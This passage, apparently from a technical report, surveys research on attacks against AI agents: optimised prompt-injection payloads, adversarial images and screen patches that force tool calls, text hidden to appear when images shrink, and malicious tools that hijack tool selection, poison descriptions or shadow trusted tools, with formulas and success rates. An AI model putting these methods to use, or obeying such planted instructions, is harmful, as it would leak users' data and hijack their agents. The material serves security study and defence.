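On the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in about 45% of attempts and GCG in about 24%. A bare command succeeded in roughly 25% of attempts in AgentDojo's Slack workspace and 20% in its bank, and almost never in the office or travel service. Both searches therefore improved on the bare command, but TAP, which produced readable text, did so by a wider margin. TAP was also faster, averaging 0.6 hours per search compared with 1.5 for GCG.

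GCG gained little from its gradients. When Hofer and colleagues chose replacement tokens at random and changed nothing else, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on two of the four services, compared with 25% for the ordinary version. Most of the benefit seems to come from testing many candidates and keeping the best. Gradients may still be useful elsewhere, since Hofer and colleagues blame part of the poor result on the limited computing budget. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tuned attacks to eight defences and got past each one more than half the time. Hofer and colleagues say those attacks used gradients, but in a simpler benchmark with a single exchange.

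GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP succeeded in under 5% of attempts. But when it looked for one wrapper that would fit many goals, it succeeded at least once in four separate searches for 30% of the pairs. Claims of authority, which often worked on Qwen on the first try, mostly failed. The payloads that worked resembled content the agent had reason to expect, such as payment details in a bill or a notice that it had to delete a file before it could use the calendar. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details, which stopped the attack.

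The result depends on which model writes the payloads. The all-purpose wrapper succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen when GPT-5 wrote them, but in only 10.7% when the smaller GPT-5-mini did. Some models refused to help, and a few returned a correctly formatted payload containing a warning to the agent not to trust it.

Hofer and colleagues tried only one kind of handwritten payload, a bare command, which is among the weakest. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) included stronger ones in *Learning to Inject*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write a suffix for a plain command. Almost every early suffix fails, so rewarding only success would teach the model almost nothing. A second model therefore compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, which gives even failed attempts a useful score.

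The learned suffixes beat the best of six handwritten templates on all four commercial models in the main comparison. The rates were 58.0% against 23.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% against 20.5% on GPT-4.1-nano, and 11.5% against 1.6% on GPT-5-nano. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 12.6% against 5.7%, but that test covered only banking tasks and used an extra filter.

The learned suffixes had an advantage in this comparison because the search could use up to 260 trials for each pair of task and goal, with feedback after every trial on whether the agent had completed both. A fixed template gets no such feedback. The gap shows what an attacker can gain from practising on the target, but an attacker who sends a single email cannot practise in this way.

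*AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model that learns from its failures, but stores the lessons as written strategies. When the agent ignores a payload, another model reads the agent's reasoning to find out why, and the attacker's model writes a new strategy. The method also picks a tool that fits the user's task, because agents often rejected calls unrelated to it. On the commercial models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, the method roughly doubled the 14.5% success rate of the best earlier attack. On open models, it averaged 58.1%, compared with 38.2%. The earlier attacks included an automated one, so the comparison isn't only with handwritten payloads.

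Reasoning before acting gave some protection. Under a handwritten attack that combined several tricks, Qwen3-8B called the attacker's tool in 26.1% of cases without its reasoning mode and 19.4% with it. Wang and colleagues found that the model's reasoning often flagged an instruction as risky or unrelated to the user's request.

### Do the strings work on other models?

An attacker who can't test strings on the target model could compute one on an open model and hope it also works on the target. Hofer and colleagues tested this with GCG strings made for Qwen3-4B. They used 20 pairs on which the attack had already worked at least sometimes, so the success rates are higher than an attacker could generally expect.

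| Model attacked | String made for one task | String made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on far larger models from the same family but lost almost all of it on models from other families. This fits the results of *Imprompter*, whose strings transferred from Mistral's open model to Mistral's product and from GLM-4 to ChatGLM. In that paper, Fu and colleagues also expected that transfer might fail for products with no related open model. Hofer and colleagues computed their strings on only one model, and strings computed on several at once might transfer more widely.

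Readable payloads may transfer better. Chen and colleagues report that their learned suffixes also worked on unseen tasks and other model families. But when Hofer and colleagues tried TAP's all-purpose wrappers on GPT-5 in the travel service, which they had kept out of the search, every attack failed.

The number of trials is another obstacle. *PISmith* (2026) reports that, in total across 13 benchmarks, TAP sent 82,110 queries to a model trained to resist prompt injection, and a reinforcement-learning attack needed 32,000. A vendor might notice so much traffic from one customer, though an attacker with a copy of an open model can run the trials unseen.

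*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore assumes that the attacker gets a single attempt on an unknown agent. Before that attempt, the method derives reusable strategies from successful and failed attacks in other environments. Across two benchmarks and three models, it beat the strongest earlier attack by 2.5 to 11.8 percentage points. Without the strategies, it did 23.1 points worse on one benchmark and 28.6 on the other.

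*Divide and Inject* (2026) also disguises an instruction. It splits the instruction into fragments, hides them in a long text or in several tool results, and adds a cue that leads the agent to put them together. If the fragments are in different tool results, a filter that checks each result separately might never receive the complete instruction. A language model revises the fragments and the cue after each attempt.

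## How can a picture make a model call a tool?

Many models accept pictures as well as text. An attacker can write instructions in a picture for the model to read, or change the picture's pixels in a faint pattern that means nothing to a person but makes the model write a tool call the attacker chose. Computing such a pattern requires a model's weights, as the search for unreadable strings did, but it is easier than that search.

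### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter or darker, whereas a search over text has to swap whole tokens. The model converts the picture into vectors and processes them alongside the vectors for the words, and every step from the pixels to the next token's probability is a smooth calculation. The gradient therefore shows, for each pixel, which small change would increase the probability of the tool call the attacker wants. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

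Tiny changes add up because a picture contains so many numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing one number by a single brightness level lowers the loss by 0.00003 on average. Changing every number by one level would then lower the loss by about 4.5, enough to raise the probability of the wanted call from 1% to about 90%. This estimate holds only for small steps, so the attacker keeps recomputing the gradient.

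### A loss with three parts

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, studied the use of this method against people who show a picture to an assistant. The picture might come from social media or a web page that the assistant opens. The attacker wants the model to answer the user's question as usual and then add the attacker's tool call. The runtime executes the call without displaying it, so the user sees only the answer.

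Let v be the original picture, δ the change to its pixels, q the user's question, r the model's normal reply and t the attacker's tool call. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises this loss:

```
L(δ) = − log P(t | q, r, v + δ)
       − λᵣ · log P(r | q, v + δ)
       + λᵢ · ‖δ‖
```

The first term is low when the model is likely to write the malicious call after its reply. The second is low when the model still gives its normal reply, and the third is low when the picture has changed little. Fu and colleagues averaged the first two terms over many questions, some about the picture and some not, because the attacker can't know what the user will ask.

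The weights λᵣ and λᵢ set the balance between the three aims. An attacker may care more about the call than the exact reply, because users accept many different replies but see a malformed call as strange text on their screen. In one test, lowering λᵣ from 1 to 0.1 raised the success rate for deleting email from 78% to 89% on questions unrelated to the picture. It also made the replies less natural, because the model began to mention things from the picture when answering those questions.

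### Results on LLaMA Adapter

Fu and colleagues tested five calls on LLaMA Adapter, an open model that accepts pictures as input. Four of the calls are the same for every user. They would delete all the user's email, send a short greeting to the attacker, send students a message with a link, or book a flight. The fifth would display a Markdown picture whose address contains the user's words, so it changes with the conversation. For each call, the researchers computed altered versions of the same three pictures, which took eight to ten hours per picture on one graphics processor.

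A reply counts as a syntax match if the runtime would execute the call in it, even if the call's arguments are wrong. It counts as an exact match if the arguments are also what the attacker wanted. The researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how much a picture had changed. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. They consider a change hard for people to notice if the score is at least 0.9, and their altered pictures scored between 0.87 and 0.94.

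The table gives the lowest and highest result among the three pictures:

| Tool call | Syntax match, questions about the picture | Exact match, questions about the picture | Exact match, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98% | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send a greeting | 92–100% | 92–100% | 58–69% |
| Send a message with a link | 86–100% | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a flight | 0–46% | 0–44% | 0–9% |
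| Copy the user's words into an address | 0–34% | 0–10% | 0–8% |

The study's abstract gives a correct-syntax rate of about 98%, which applies to the email calls but not the other two. The flight-booking call requires a long piece of JSON with many special characters. The last call, the only one that would steal the conversation, worked worst. Even among the email calls, one picture made the model send the message with the link 86% of the time but never with exactly the right arguments.

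Each figure in the table is also the best of three runs. The runs differed only in their random starting point, yet one could produce an almost perfect attack while another failed completely. Reporting the best run is reasonable because an attacker would also keep the best picture, but a single run would often do worse.

Three graduate students judged whether the replies were natural and reasonable, but not whether the pictures looked altered. For questions about the picture, 37% of the replies passed with the attack and 48% without it. For other questions, 77% passed with the attack and 86% without it. GPT-4 was given one reply to an altered picture mixed with three ordinary ones. For questions about the picture, it picked out the odd one 83% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A real user has no ordinary replies to compare, so the students' task was closer to what a victim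 would face.

### Allowing more visible changes

Fu and colleagues had more success with the harder calls when they stopped penalising changes to the picture and took larger steps. For one picture, exact matches for the flight booking rose from 20% to 98% on questions about the picture, while the SSIM fell from 0.90 to 0.51. Copying the user's words remained difficult. At an SSIM of 0.52, the model always produced a valid call, but only 20% of the calls contained an exact copy.

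*Imprompter* presents a text attack that sends words from a conversation to an outside server, and a version that uses pictures. Fu and colleagues altered six pictures to attack PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google, with no penalty for changing the pictures. The altered pictures produced tool calls with valid syntax in 82.0 to 87.8% of replies, and 73.0 to 86.3% of the words in those calls came from the conversation.

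These rates are much higher than those for the similar call in 2023, but the task was more forgiving because the model had to pick out some important words rather than copy a whole question exactly. The changes were also easier to see, with SSIM scores from 0.583 to 0.785. The added noise was hard to spot in one picture of doughnuts with dotted frosting against a blurred background, so an attacker could choose pictures that hide the noise well. The researchers found no commercial agent that read pictures and met their other conditions, and they tested the attack only on their own computers.

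At about the same time, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, altered pictures to make the open model LLaVA write a call that would email the user's text to an attacker. This worked in 96% of trials when no pixel value could change by more than an eighth of its range. GCG, the standard search for unreadable strings, scored 0% on the same task because the model wrote parts of the call but never completed it correctly. *Imprompter* later succeeded with text, which shows that the task was harder for strings but still possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, altered pictures to influence what a model said about them instead of which tool it called. The pictures could give answers a political slant or add a link chosen by the attacker, which worked in 22 to 31% of answers on three open models. Some pictures worked better than written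 instructions. LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time with an altered picture and 1% of the time when the prompt asked for Spanish.

### Agents that work from screenshots

Some agents operate a computer from screenshots. The runtime captures the screen, and a screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and other elements and describes them in text. The model receives the marked screenshot, the descriptions and the user's request, then writes code that moves the mouse, types text or starts programs. Any picture on the screen becomes part of the model's input, even if it is unrelated to the user's task.

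In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked such agents with malicious image patches, which are altered areas of the screen. They put a patch in a desktop background or a picture posted on the social network Bluesky. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen.

An attacker who posts a picture doesn't control the rest of the screenshot, which makes the patch harder to optimise. The parser must not draw a box across the patch, and the patch must not change what the parser finds elsewhere. The parser has no usable gradient, so the researchers ran it first, optimised the patch on the marked screenshot, and regularly checked that the parser still drew no box across it. The runtime also resizes the screenshot before the model reads it, so they replaced that step with a smooth approximation. They stopped when the model gave every token of the malicious code a probability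 above 99%.

The experiments used two pieces of code, one that fills up the computer's memory and one that opens a pornographic website. A trial succeeded only if the model wrote the code exactly. A patch made for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair, and worked 31 to 100% of the time with other requests. It never worked on other screenshots, even though they differed only in the position of the desktop icons or in the surrounding posts.

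Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch on every combination of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. The table shows how these patches performed on an agent that used Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters. The middle column gives the results when the model always chose its most likely next token, and the last column gives the results when it drew each token at random according to its probabilities, as chat products often do to vary their answers.

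| Test | Most likely token | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screenshots used to make the patch | 100% | 90–93% |
| New requests and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests and screenshots, different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New posts around the patch, after the agent had found the website itself | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The last row is closest to ordinary use. The user asks for a summary of the latest posts, and the agent opens the browser and goes to the website before it encounters the patch. By then, its context includes a record of those steps, which was absent during the optimisation. The tests still favoured the attacker, because the malicious post was always the first in the feed and no icons covered the patch on the desktop.

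Aichberger and colleagues also describe, but did not test, patches that would send private data to the attacker or make the agent share the post so that the attack spreads like a worm. They assume that a patch able to trigger two different programs could trigger others. This is plausible for fixed code, but the results on LLaMA Adapter suggest that code containing the user's own data would be harder to trigger.

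### Do the patterns work on other models?

In every attack so far, the researchers used the target model's weights to compute the altered picture. Fu and colleagues did not test their 2023 pictures on other models. Studies that ran such tests mostly found that the attack stopped working.

Bailey and colleagues computed pictures that made the open model LLaVA write a fixed sentence. None of them worked on another open model, BLIP-2, and pictures made for BLIP-2 did not work on LLaVA. The researchers then optimised one picture for both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP. It succeeded in 99.8% of trials on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but in none on BLIP-2, which had not been used in the optimisation. An attacker can thus exploit several models with one picture if they have the weights of all of them.

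Aichberger and colleagues had a similar result with much more closely related models. They made a patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it worked on them in at least nine out of ten cases. It failed on the 90-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, although the version with that training was one of the three. They point out that even a success rate of one in a million could harm hundreds of people if such agents had hundreds of millions of users, but the rate for this attack depends on how many agents use a model that the patch was made for.

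Zhang and colleagues' pictures transferred better among open models. A picture computed on one version of MiniGPT-4 raised the share of negative answers on a smaller version from 12% to 43%. A negative answer is an easier target than a tool call because it can take many forms, while a tool call allows almost no variation. On GPT-4o, the only closed model they tried, the pictures had little effect. Pictures meant to produce positive answers did so 23% of the time, compared with 28% without an attack. Pictures meant to produce negative answers did so 6% of the time, compared with 5% without an attack.

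Optimised strings also lost most of their effect when used on another family of models. There is less evidence for pictures, and most of the models tested are old. None of this evidence includes an example of a hidden pixel pattern that made a closed model call a tool.

### Pictures that a closed model can read

Attacks on closed models have worked better when the picture contains something the model can recognise. The simplest example is a deceptive pop-up window. Aichberger and colleagues describe earlier research that added pop-ups to OSWorld and VisualWebArena, two test environments for computer-using agents. The agents interacted with the pop-ups and failed their tasks much more often. This attack doesn't require access to the model's gradients or weights, but a person watching the screen would see the pop-up.

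An attacker can hide text in a picture that becomes easier to see when software shrinks the image. For example, the letters might be slightly darker areas in a picture of dense leaves. At full size, the leaves distract from the letters. Shrinking the picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side merges each block of about 8 by 8 pixels into one, which blurs the leaves together but keeps the letters visible. If the runtime shrinks the picture before the model reads it, the model may see an instruction that the user did not.

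In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to make such pictures. They gave it the hidden text as black letters on white and a description of a busy scene, such as woven cloth or reptile scales. They then tested each picture at both sizes with an open model, Qwen2.5-VL. They kept the pictures whose text it could read only at the small size, trained the generator on them and repeated the process. They did not need the weights of the models they planned to attack.

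The researchers finished all 300 test pictures before showing any to four closed models. Each model had to describe the picture and any text in it. An attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden text in the small version but not in the full-size one. The success rates were 62.7% on Qwen3.5-Plus, 60.3% on GPT-4o, 57.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.3% on Gemini 3 Flash. None of these is its maker's current flagship, so the rates on today's strongest models may differ.

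The effect depends heavily on how small the picture becomes:

| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues themselves shrank the pictures to 64 pixels as a stress test. They don't claim that any of the four products shrinks pictures this much before its model reads them. They tested only whether the model reported the text, not whether people could see it at full size.

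*Chameleon* (2025) reports a higher success rate for text hidden this way. Its method, which keeps revising the picture according to the target model's replies, had a success rate of 84.5% across different degrees of shrinking, compared with 32.1% for attacks that use a fixed picture. Zhao and colleagues did not allow such revisions, so their rate is closer to what an attacker could expect from posting one picture without revising it.

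Hidden text can survive the kind of processing that websites often apply to uploaded pictures. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate was between 67 and 69% after blurring, JPEG compression or covering random parts of the pictures, compared with 68% for untouched pictures. The letters are large shapes, so they survive changes that mainly affect fine detail.

Two agents tested by Zhao and colleagues reported hidden instructions far more often than they took actions that served the attacker. The researchers put the 300 pictures on web pages that contained both ordinary controls and controls belonging to the attacker, then let the agents use the pages. The agent with Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.7% of cases, up from 37.3% at baseline, and took an action that served the attacker in 12 cases, up from 7. The agent with GPT-4o reported the instruction in 30.3%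 of cases, up from 12.7%, and took such an action in 11 cases, up from 5.

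## How can a malicious tool get itself chosen and steer the others?

An attacker can publish their own tool and wait for agents to use it, instead of planting text in someone else's email or web page. But an agent may have thousands of tools to choose from, so the attacker first has to get the model to read the tool's description.

### How an agent picks a tool

The mail assistant has only four tools, so all their descriptions fit easily into its context. An agent with thousands of tools can't read every description for every request, so a separate program, the retriever, draws up a shortlist. It converts the request and each description into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It keeps the k descriptions closest to the request, and the model picks from those. If T is the user's request, D the set of descriptions and M the model, then:

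```
shortlist   = the k descriptions d in D with the highest similarity(T, d)
chosen tool = M(T, shortlist)
```

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow, and the description of the attacker's tool contains only an instruction to choose it. The instruction has nothing to do with the weather, so the retriever leaves the tool off the shortlist and the model never reads the description. A description full of words about the weather would get the tool onto the shortlist, but would give the model no reason to prefer it to the legitimate weather tools.

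Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, measured how much each stage matters. Their attack, ToolHijacker, writes a description in two parts, one aimed at the retriever and one at the model. They tested the parts together and separately on GPT-4o, using 100 wordings of the same task:

| Description | Shortlisted | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
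| Only the part for the retriever | 100% | 5% |
| Only the part for the model | 65% | 63% |

When the malicious tool's description contained only the part aimed at the model, GPT-4o chose the tool almost every time it was on the shortlist, but the tool was missing from a third of the shortlists.

### Writing a description that wins both stages

The attacker in ToolHijacker knows which task to target, such as questions about the weather, but can't see the other tools, the retriever or the model, or send the agent test requests. Instead, they practise on a substitute system with an open model, five sample requests and four rival tools for each request.

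The attacker wants a description that the practice model picks for all five requests. The number of successes is always a whole number, so it has no gradient to follow. Shi and colleagues therefore optimise the two parts separately, in two ways.

The simpler method doesn't use gradients. A language model reads the sample requests and writes a general description of a tool that could answer them, so the description resembles the requests. For the second part, Llama 3.3 70B writes two variations of each candidate text. The practice model then chooses a tool for each of the five requests, and up to ten of the most successful candidates go into the next round. This search is based on TAP, which other researchers have used to write readable payloads for tool results.

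The other way swaps individual tokens. In the first part, it looks for tokens that bring the description closer to the sample requests according to Contriever, an open retriever. In the second part, S, it minimises this loss on Llama 3 8B:

```
L(S) = Σᵢ [ − log P(o | Tᵢ, S) − 2 · log P(n | Tᵢ, S) + 0.1 · H(S) ]
```

Here Tᵢ is a sample request, o is the reply that picks the attacker's tool, and n is the tool's name. H(S) is low when S reads like ordinary text. *Imprompter* also gave extra weight to one part of the output. Its search avoided readable text, but a tool description has to look normal.

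Shi and colleagues then added one malicious tool to each of two public collections and tested eight models on seven tasks per collection. They used 100 new wordings of each task. The ranges run from the least to the most affected model:

| | MetaTool (199 honest tools) | ToolBench (9,650 honest tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool chosen, no attack | 98.4–100% | 86.7–98.1% |
| Malicious tool chosen, without gradients | 83.4–99.7% | 77.6–93.3% |
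| Malicious tool chosen, with gradients | 79.0–100% | 70.0–96.3% |

Handwritten payloads did much worse, mainly because the retriever seldom shortlisted them. On GPT-4o, the best of five kinds worked 32% of the time on MetaTool and 30% on ToolBench.

The descriptions also transferred well between model families. The gradient version, computed on Llama 3 8B, worked on GPT-4o 92% of the time on MetaTool, while the unreadable strings that Hofer and colleagues computed on Qwen failed almost completely on GPT-5 and Claude. The difference in the models' ages may explain part of this gap, but getting a tool chosen was probably also an easier task. The attacker's tool appeared to suit the request, so the model could choose it without violating any instructions.

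The test prompt also told the model to choose exactly one tool and reply only with its name. A real agent could call several tools, ask the user a question or answer without a tool. Shi and colleagues measured whether the model named the malicious tool, and no tool ran. All eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

The attacker needs little knowledge but must get a malicious tool into the collection. A reviewer might not notice the malicious descriptions, because they were about as long as legitimate ones and stayed on topic. One automatic check, which looks for text that distracts a model from a known instruction, missed all of them.

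### Collecting requests before interfering

An attacker who knows what users ask for can write more effective tool descriptions. *From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ToolCommander, an attack based on this idea. The attacker first publishes tools that ask for the user's request as an argument and record it, then uses the stolen requests to write tools that push agents towards a particular product or away from its rivals.

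Wang and colleagues took requests about YouTube, email and stocks from ToolBench. They used 40% of the requests to write the malicious tools, one tool per request, and kept the rest for testing. They assumed that the attacker had the retriever's weights and could compute a 64-token suffix that brought each description closer to the sample requests. The table shows the share of new requests that the tools captured:

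| Retriever and model | YouTube | Email | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 78% | 92% |
| Contriever, Llama 3 8B | 61% | 54% | 88% |
| Contriever, Qwen2 7B | 14% | 15% | 39% |
| ToolBench's retriever, GPT-4o mini | 42% | 50% | 56% |
| ToolBench's retriever, Llama 3 8B | 37% | 24% | 51% |
| ToolBench's retriever, Qwen2 7B | 14% | 14% | 24% |

When ToolBench's retriever shortlisted a malicious tool, GPT-4o mini almost always sent its request to one, so the retriever was the main obstacle to the attack. That retriever, which its developers trained specifically to find tools, shortlisted fewer malicious tools than the general-purpose Contriever.

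In the second stage, the attacker wants agents to use a particular tool. If that tool is on the shortlist, the malicious tool returns an instruction to call it. If it isn't, the malicious tool returns a false claim that the other tools don't work.

The study's abstract reports success rates of 100% for both tactics in certain cases, but these rates count only runs in which the model had already called the malicious tool. For example, GPT-4o mini with ToolBench's retriever called that tool for 39% of new requests about YouTube. The false report worked in all of those runs, so its success rate across all the requests was at most 39%.

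Forcing a call to the favoured tool was harder. On new requests, again with GPT-4o mini and ToolBench's retriever, it worked in 39% of attempts for YouTube, 20% for email and 6% for stocks. After adding stolen requests to the attacker's collection, Wang and colleagues reported rates of 100%, 33% and 43%, and concluded that the theft made the second stage much more effective. However, they measured these higher rates on the same requests they had used to write the tools, so the improvement is partly because requests the attacker already has are easier to target.

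In ToolCommander, an attacker without the retriever's weights joins the sample requests together and uses them as the tool's description. ToolBench's retriever shortlisted these malicious tools for 5 to 26% of new requests, compared with 39 to 56% with the optimised suffix. ToolHijacker also had no access to the target's retriever, but it reached nearly every shortlist. The difference is probably due in part to the test requests, which were rewordings of one task for ToolHijacker but shared only a keyword for ToolCommander.

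An attacker would have to publish many tools, some with a strange suffix and others with a list of users' questions instead of a description. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a program inspecting the store might notice them, and that the attack assumes a store with little or no vetting.

### Getting in before or after a trusted tool

A malicious tool can get itself chosen by offering to help with an honest tool rather than replace it. A YouTube search tool in the popular agent framework LangChain expects a comma-separated list as input, so an attacker can publish a tool that prepares such lists. The agent calls the attacker's tool first and passes its output to the YouTube tool. If the user searches for a political candidate, the attacker's tool can add the word "scandal" to the search.

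*Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues from the 2026 NDSS security conference, calls this cross-tool harvesting and polluting. Harvesting means collecting data that the agent got from the user or other tools, usually by asking for it in the malicious tool's arguments. Polluting means changing a legitimate tool's inputs or outputs.

Many legitimate tools can be exploited this way. For example, a financial news tool needs a company's stock symbol instead of its name. Li and colleagues wrote a tool that looks up symbols, and agents used it even though GPT-4o mini already knew the symbols and could search for news without help. In one test, the malicious tool changed Netflix's symbol to Nike's. A malicious tool can also run after a legitimate one if it is presented as a check on the result. One of their examples supposedly checks the data's format but raises every stock price by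 10%.

Li and colleagues built a program called Chord to test real tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex frameworks. They collected 281 tools and tested 66 that they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment. For each tool, GPT-4o wrote one malicious companion to run before it and another to run after it. Chord tested each companion by giving the agent five tasks. If the companion worked fewer than three times, Chord revised the companion's description and tried again.

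| Outcome | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | Total (66 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the malicious companion | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Companion collected data | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Companion changed data | 22 | 23 | 45 |

A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of the five rounds in either position, but most hijackings were more reliable than that. Among the tools that Chord hijacked, the median success rate was 100% when the companion ran first. When it ran second, the median was 60% on LangChain and 80% on LlamaIndex. Changing the data was less reliable, working in two or more of the five rounds on only half the tools vulnerable to it.

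An honest tool is "vulnerable" here because of a weakness in how the agent plans its work. The tool need not have a bug, so its developer may have nothing to repair.

GPT-4o used the malicious companions more often than two other models. When the companion was supposed to run first, the success rate was 75% on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-OSS 120B and 26% on Llama 4 Scout. Llama often called both tools at once or wrote invalid calls, and Li and colleagues conclude that weaker models may fail to understand how the tools depend on each other. But GPT-4o had written the companions, which may have given the attack an advantage on that model.

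A malicious helper has to compete with any honest tool that does the same job. Li and colleagues used a language model to rewrite tool descriptions, compared them in pairs and kept those that agents preferred. Advertising speed and efficiency often worked. In one test, Qwen2.5 chose a malicious search tool whose description promised quick responses over Google Search for all 30 questions. In a larger test, GPT-4o mini always chose the tool with the rewritten description over Google Search or Brave Search but never over You Search or Jina Search, whose descriptions already included some features that models seemed to like. In many comparisons, Llama 3.1 chose the malicious tool about half the time because it tended to pick whichever tool came first.

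The attacker only needs to know the honest tool's public description. Chord put the malicious companions directly into the agent's set of tools, so the study doesn't show how often developers would install one. Developers might install one without looking closely, since LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools at once. Li and colleagues found that the two frameworks' review guidelines weren't designed for security, and that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and tools, let developers publish tools without vetting. Honest descriptions also contain phrases such as "you must", so a filter can't treat every forceful instruction as malicious.

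### Descriptions that act without a call

A malicious tool can affect the agent even if the agent never calls it, because the descriptions D in the formula M(D, T, (C₁, O₁), …) influence every call. If the runtime loads every description into the context, an instruction in one tool's description can change how the model uses another tool. In MCP, this is called tool poisoning. If a retriever chooses which descriptions to load, the malicious one has to reach the shortlist first.

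Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer built an MCP server with a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to read the user's MCP settings and a private key for logging into other computers, then include both in an extra argument called "sidenote". They also instructed it to distract the user with an explanation of addition. Cursor's agent followed these instructions.

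The first attack required the agent to call the malicious tool, but a second demonstration did not. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to their own server with the addition tool, whose description said that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, the agent used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker's address. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer call this shadowing. The log showed only a call to the trusted tool, and the wrong recipient appeared only in that call's arguments.

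Cursor asked the user to confirm calls, but its dialog box showed a simplified version, and even the expanded view hid the stolen key. The model read the tool's full description, which many MCP applications didn't show to the user. Invariant Labs showed that the attack was possible in Cursor at the time but didn't report success rates. The company also sells security products for agents.

MCPTox, a benchmark released in August 2025, tested poisoned tool descriptions on 45 real MCP servers and 20 models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the highest success rate was 72.8%, and the models almost never refused. We can't tell from the highest rate how the typical model did.

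Microsoft published guidance on 30 June 2026 warning that poisoned tool descriptions could make agents leak data through tool calls that the user or company had already approved (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*, 2026). PointGuard AI's *Poisoned MCP Tool Descriptions Turn Trust into Risk* notes that Microsoft had demonstrated the attack but that there were no confirmed reports of its use against real victims.

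In tool poisoning, the server's owner is the attacker. An honest server can also pass on text that a third party planted elsewhere, and some attacks on coding agents begin this way.

### Changed descriptions and duplicate names

Reading a tool's description before installing it helps only if the description stays the same. An MCP server sends its descriptions whenever the runtime requests them, so its owner can replace a harmless description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. An attacker could combine it with shadowing. The user would then have approved the tool while its description was harmless, and the log would show calls only to trusted tools.

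LangChain tools can change in a similar way. Li and colleagues found that some toolkits load their tools' names and descriptions from the developer's server when the agent starts. Someone reviewing the published code would see a general description of the toolkit but not the text the model will read.

Invariant Labs recommends recording a checksum, a short code computed from a tool's description, and checking that the description still matches it before using the tool. Microsoft's *MCP03* also suggests checksums or signatures, along with a registry of approved tools and a scan of every description before deployment. A checksum detects changes, so it wouldn't help if the description was already malicious when the user approved it.

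A malicious server can also offer a tool with the same name as a trusted server's tool. Tool calls identify tools by name, so if both servers offer `send_email`, the runtime needs a rule for deciding which one gets the call. If the malicious server gets it, the attacker receives the call and all its arguments, unlike in shadowing. Willison lists intercepting calls to a trusted server among the dangers of connecting an agent to several servers. A runtime can avoid the name confusion by including the server's name in the tool's name.

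### A malicious server in use

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it described as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. Its developer had copied Postmark's genuine code from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

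The package worked normally up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The agent called the right tool with the right recipient, and the theft happened after the runtime had passed on the call, so even a model that ignored every planted instruction would have leaked the emails. Users could have avoided the malicious code by staying on an earlier version. A checksum of the tool's description alone would not have revealed it, because the description didn't have to change.

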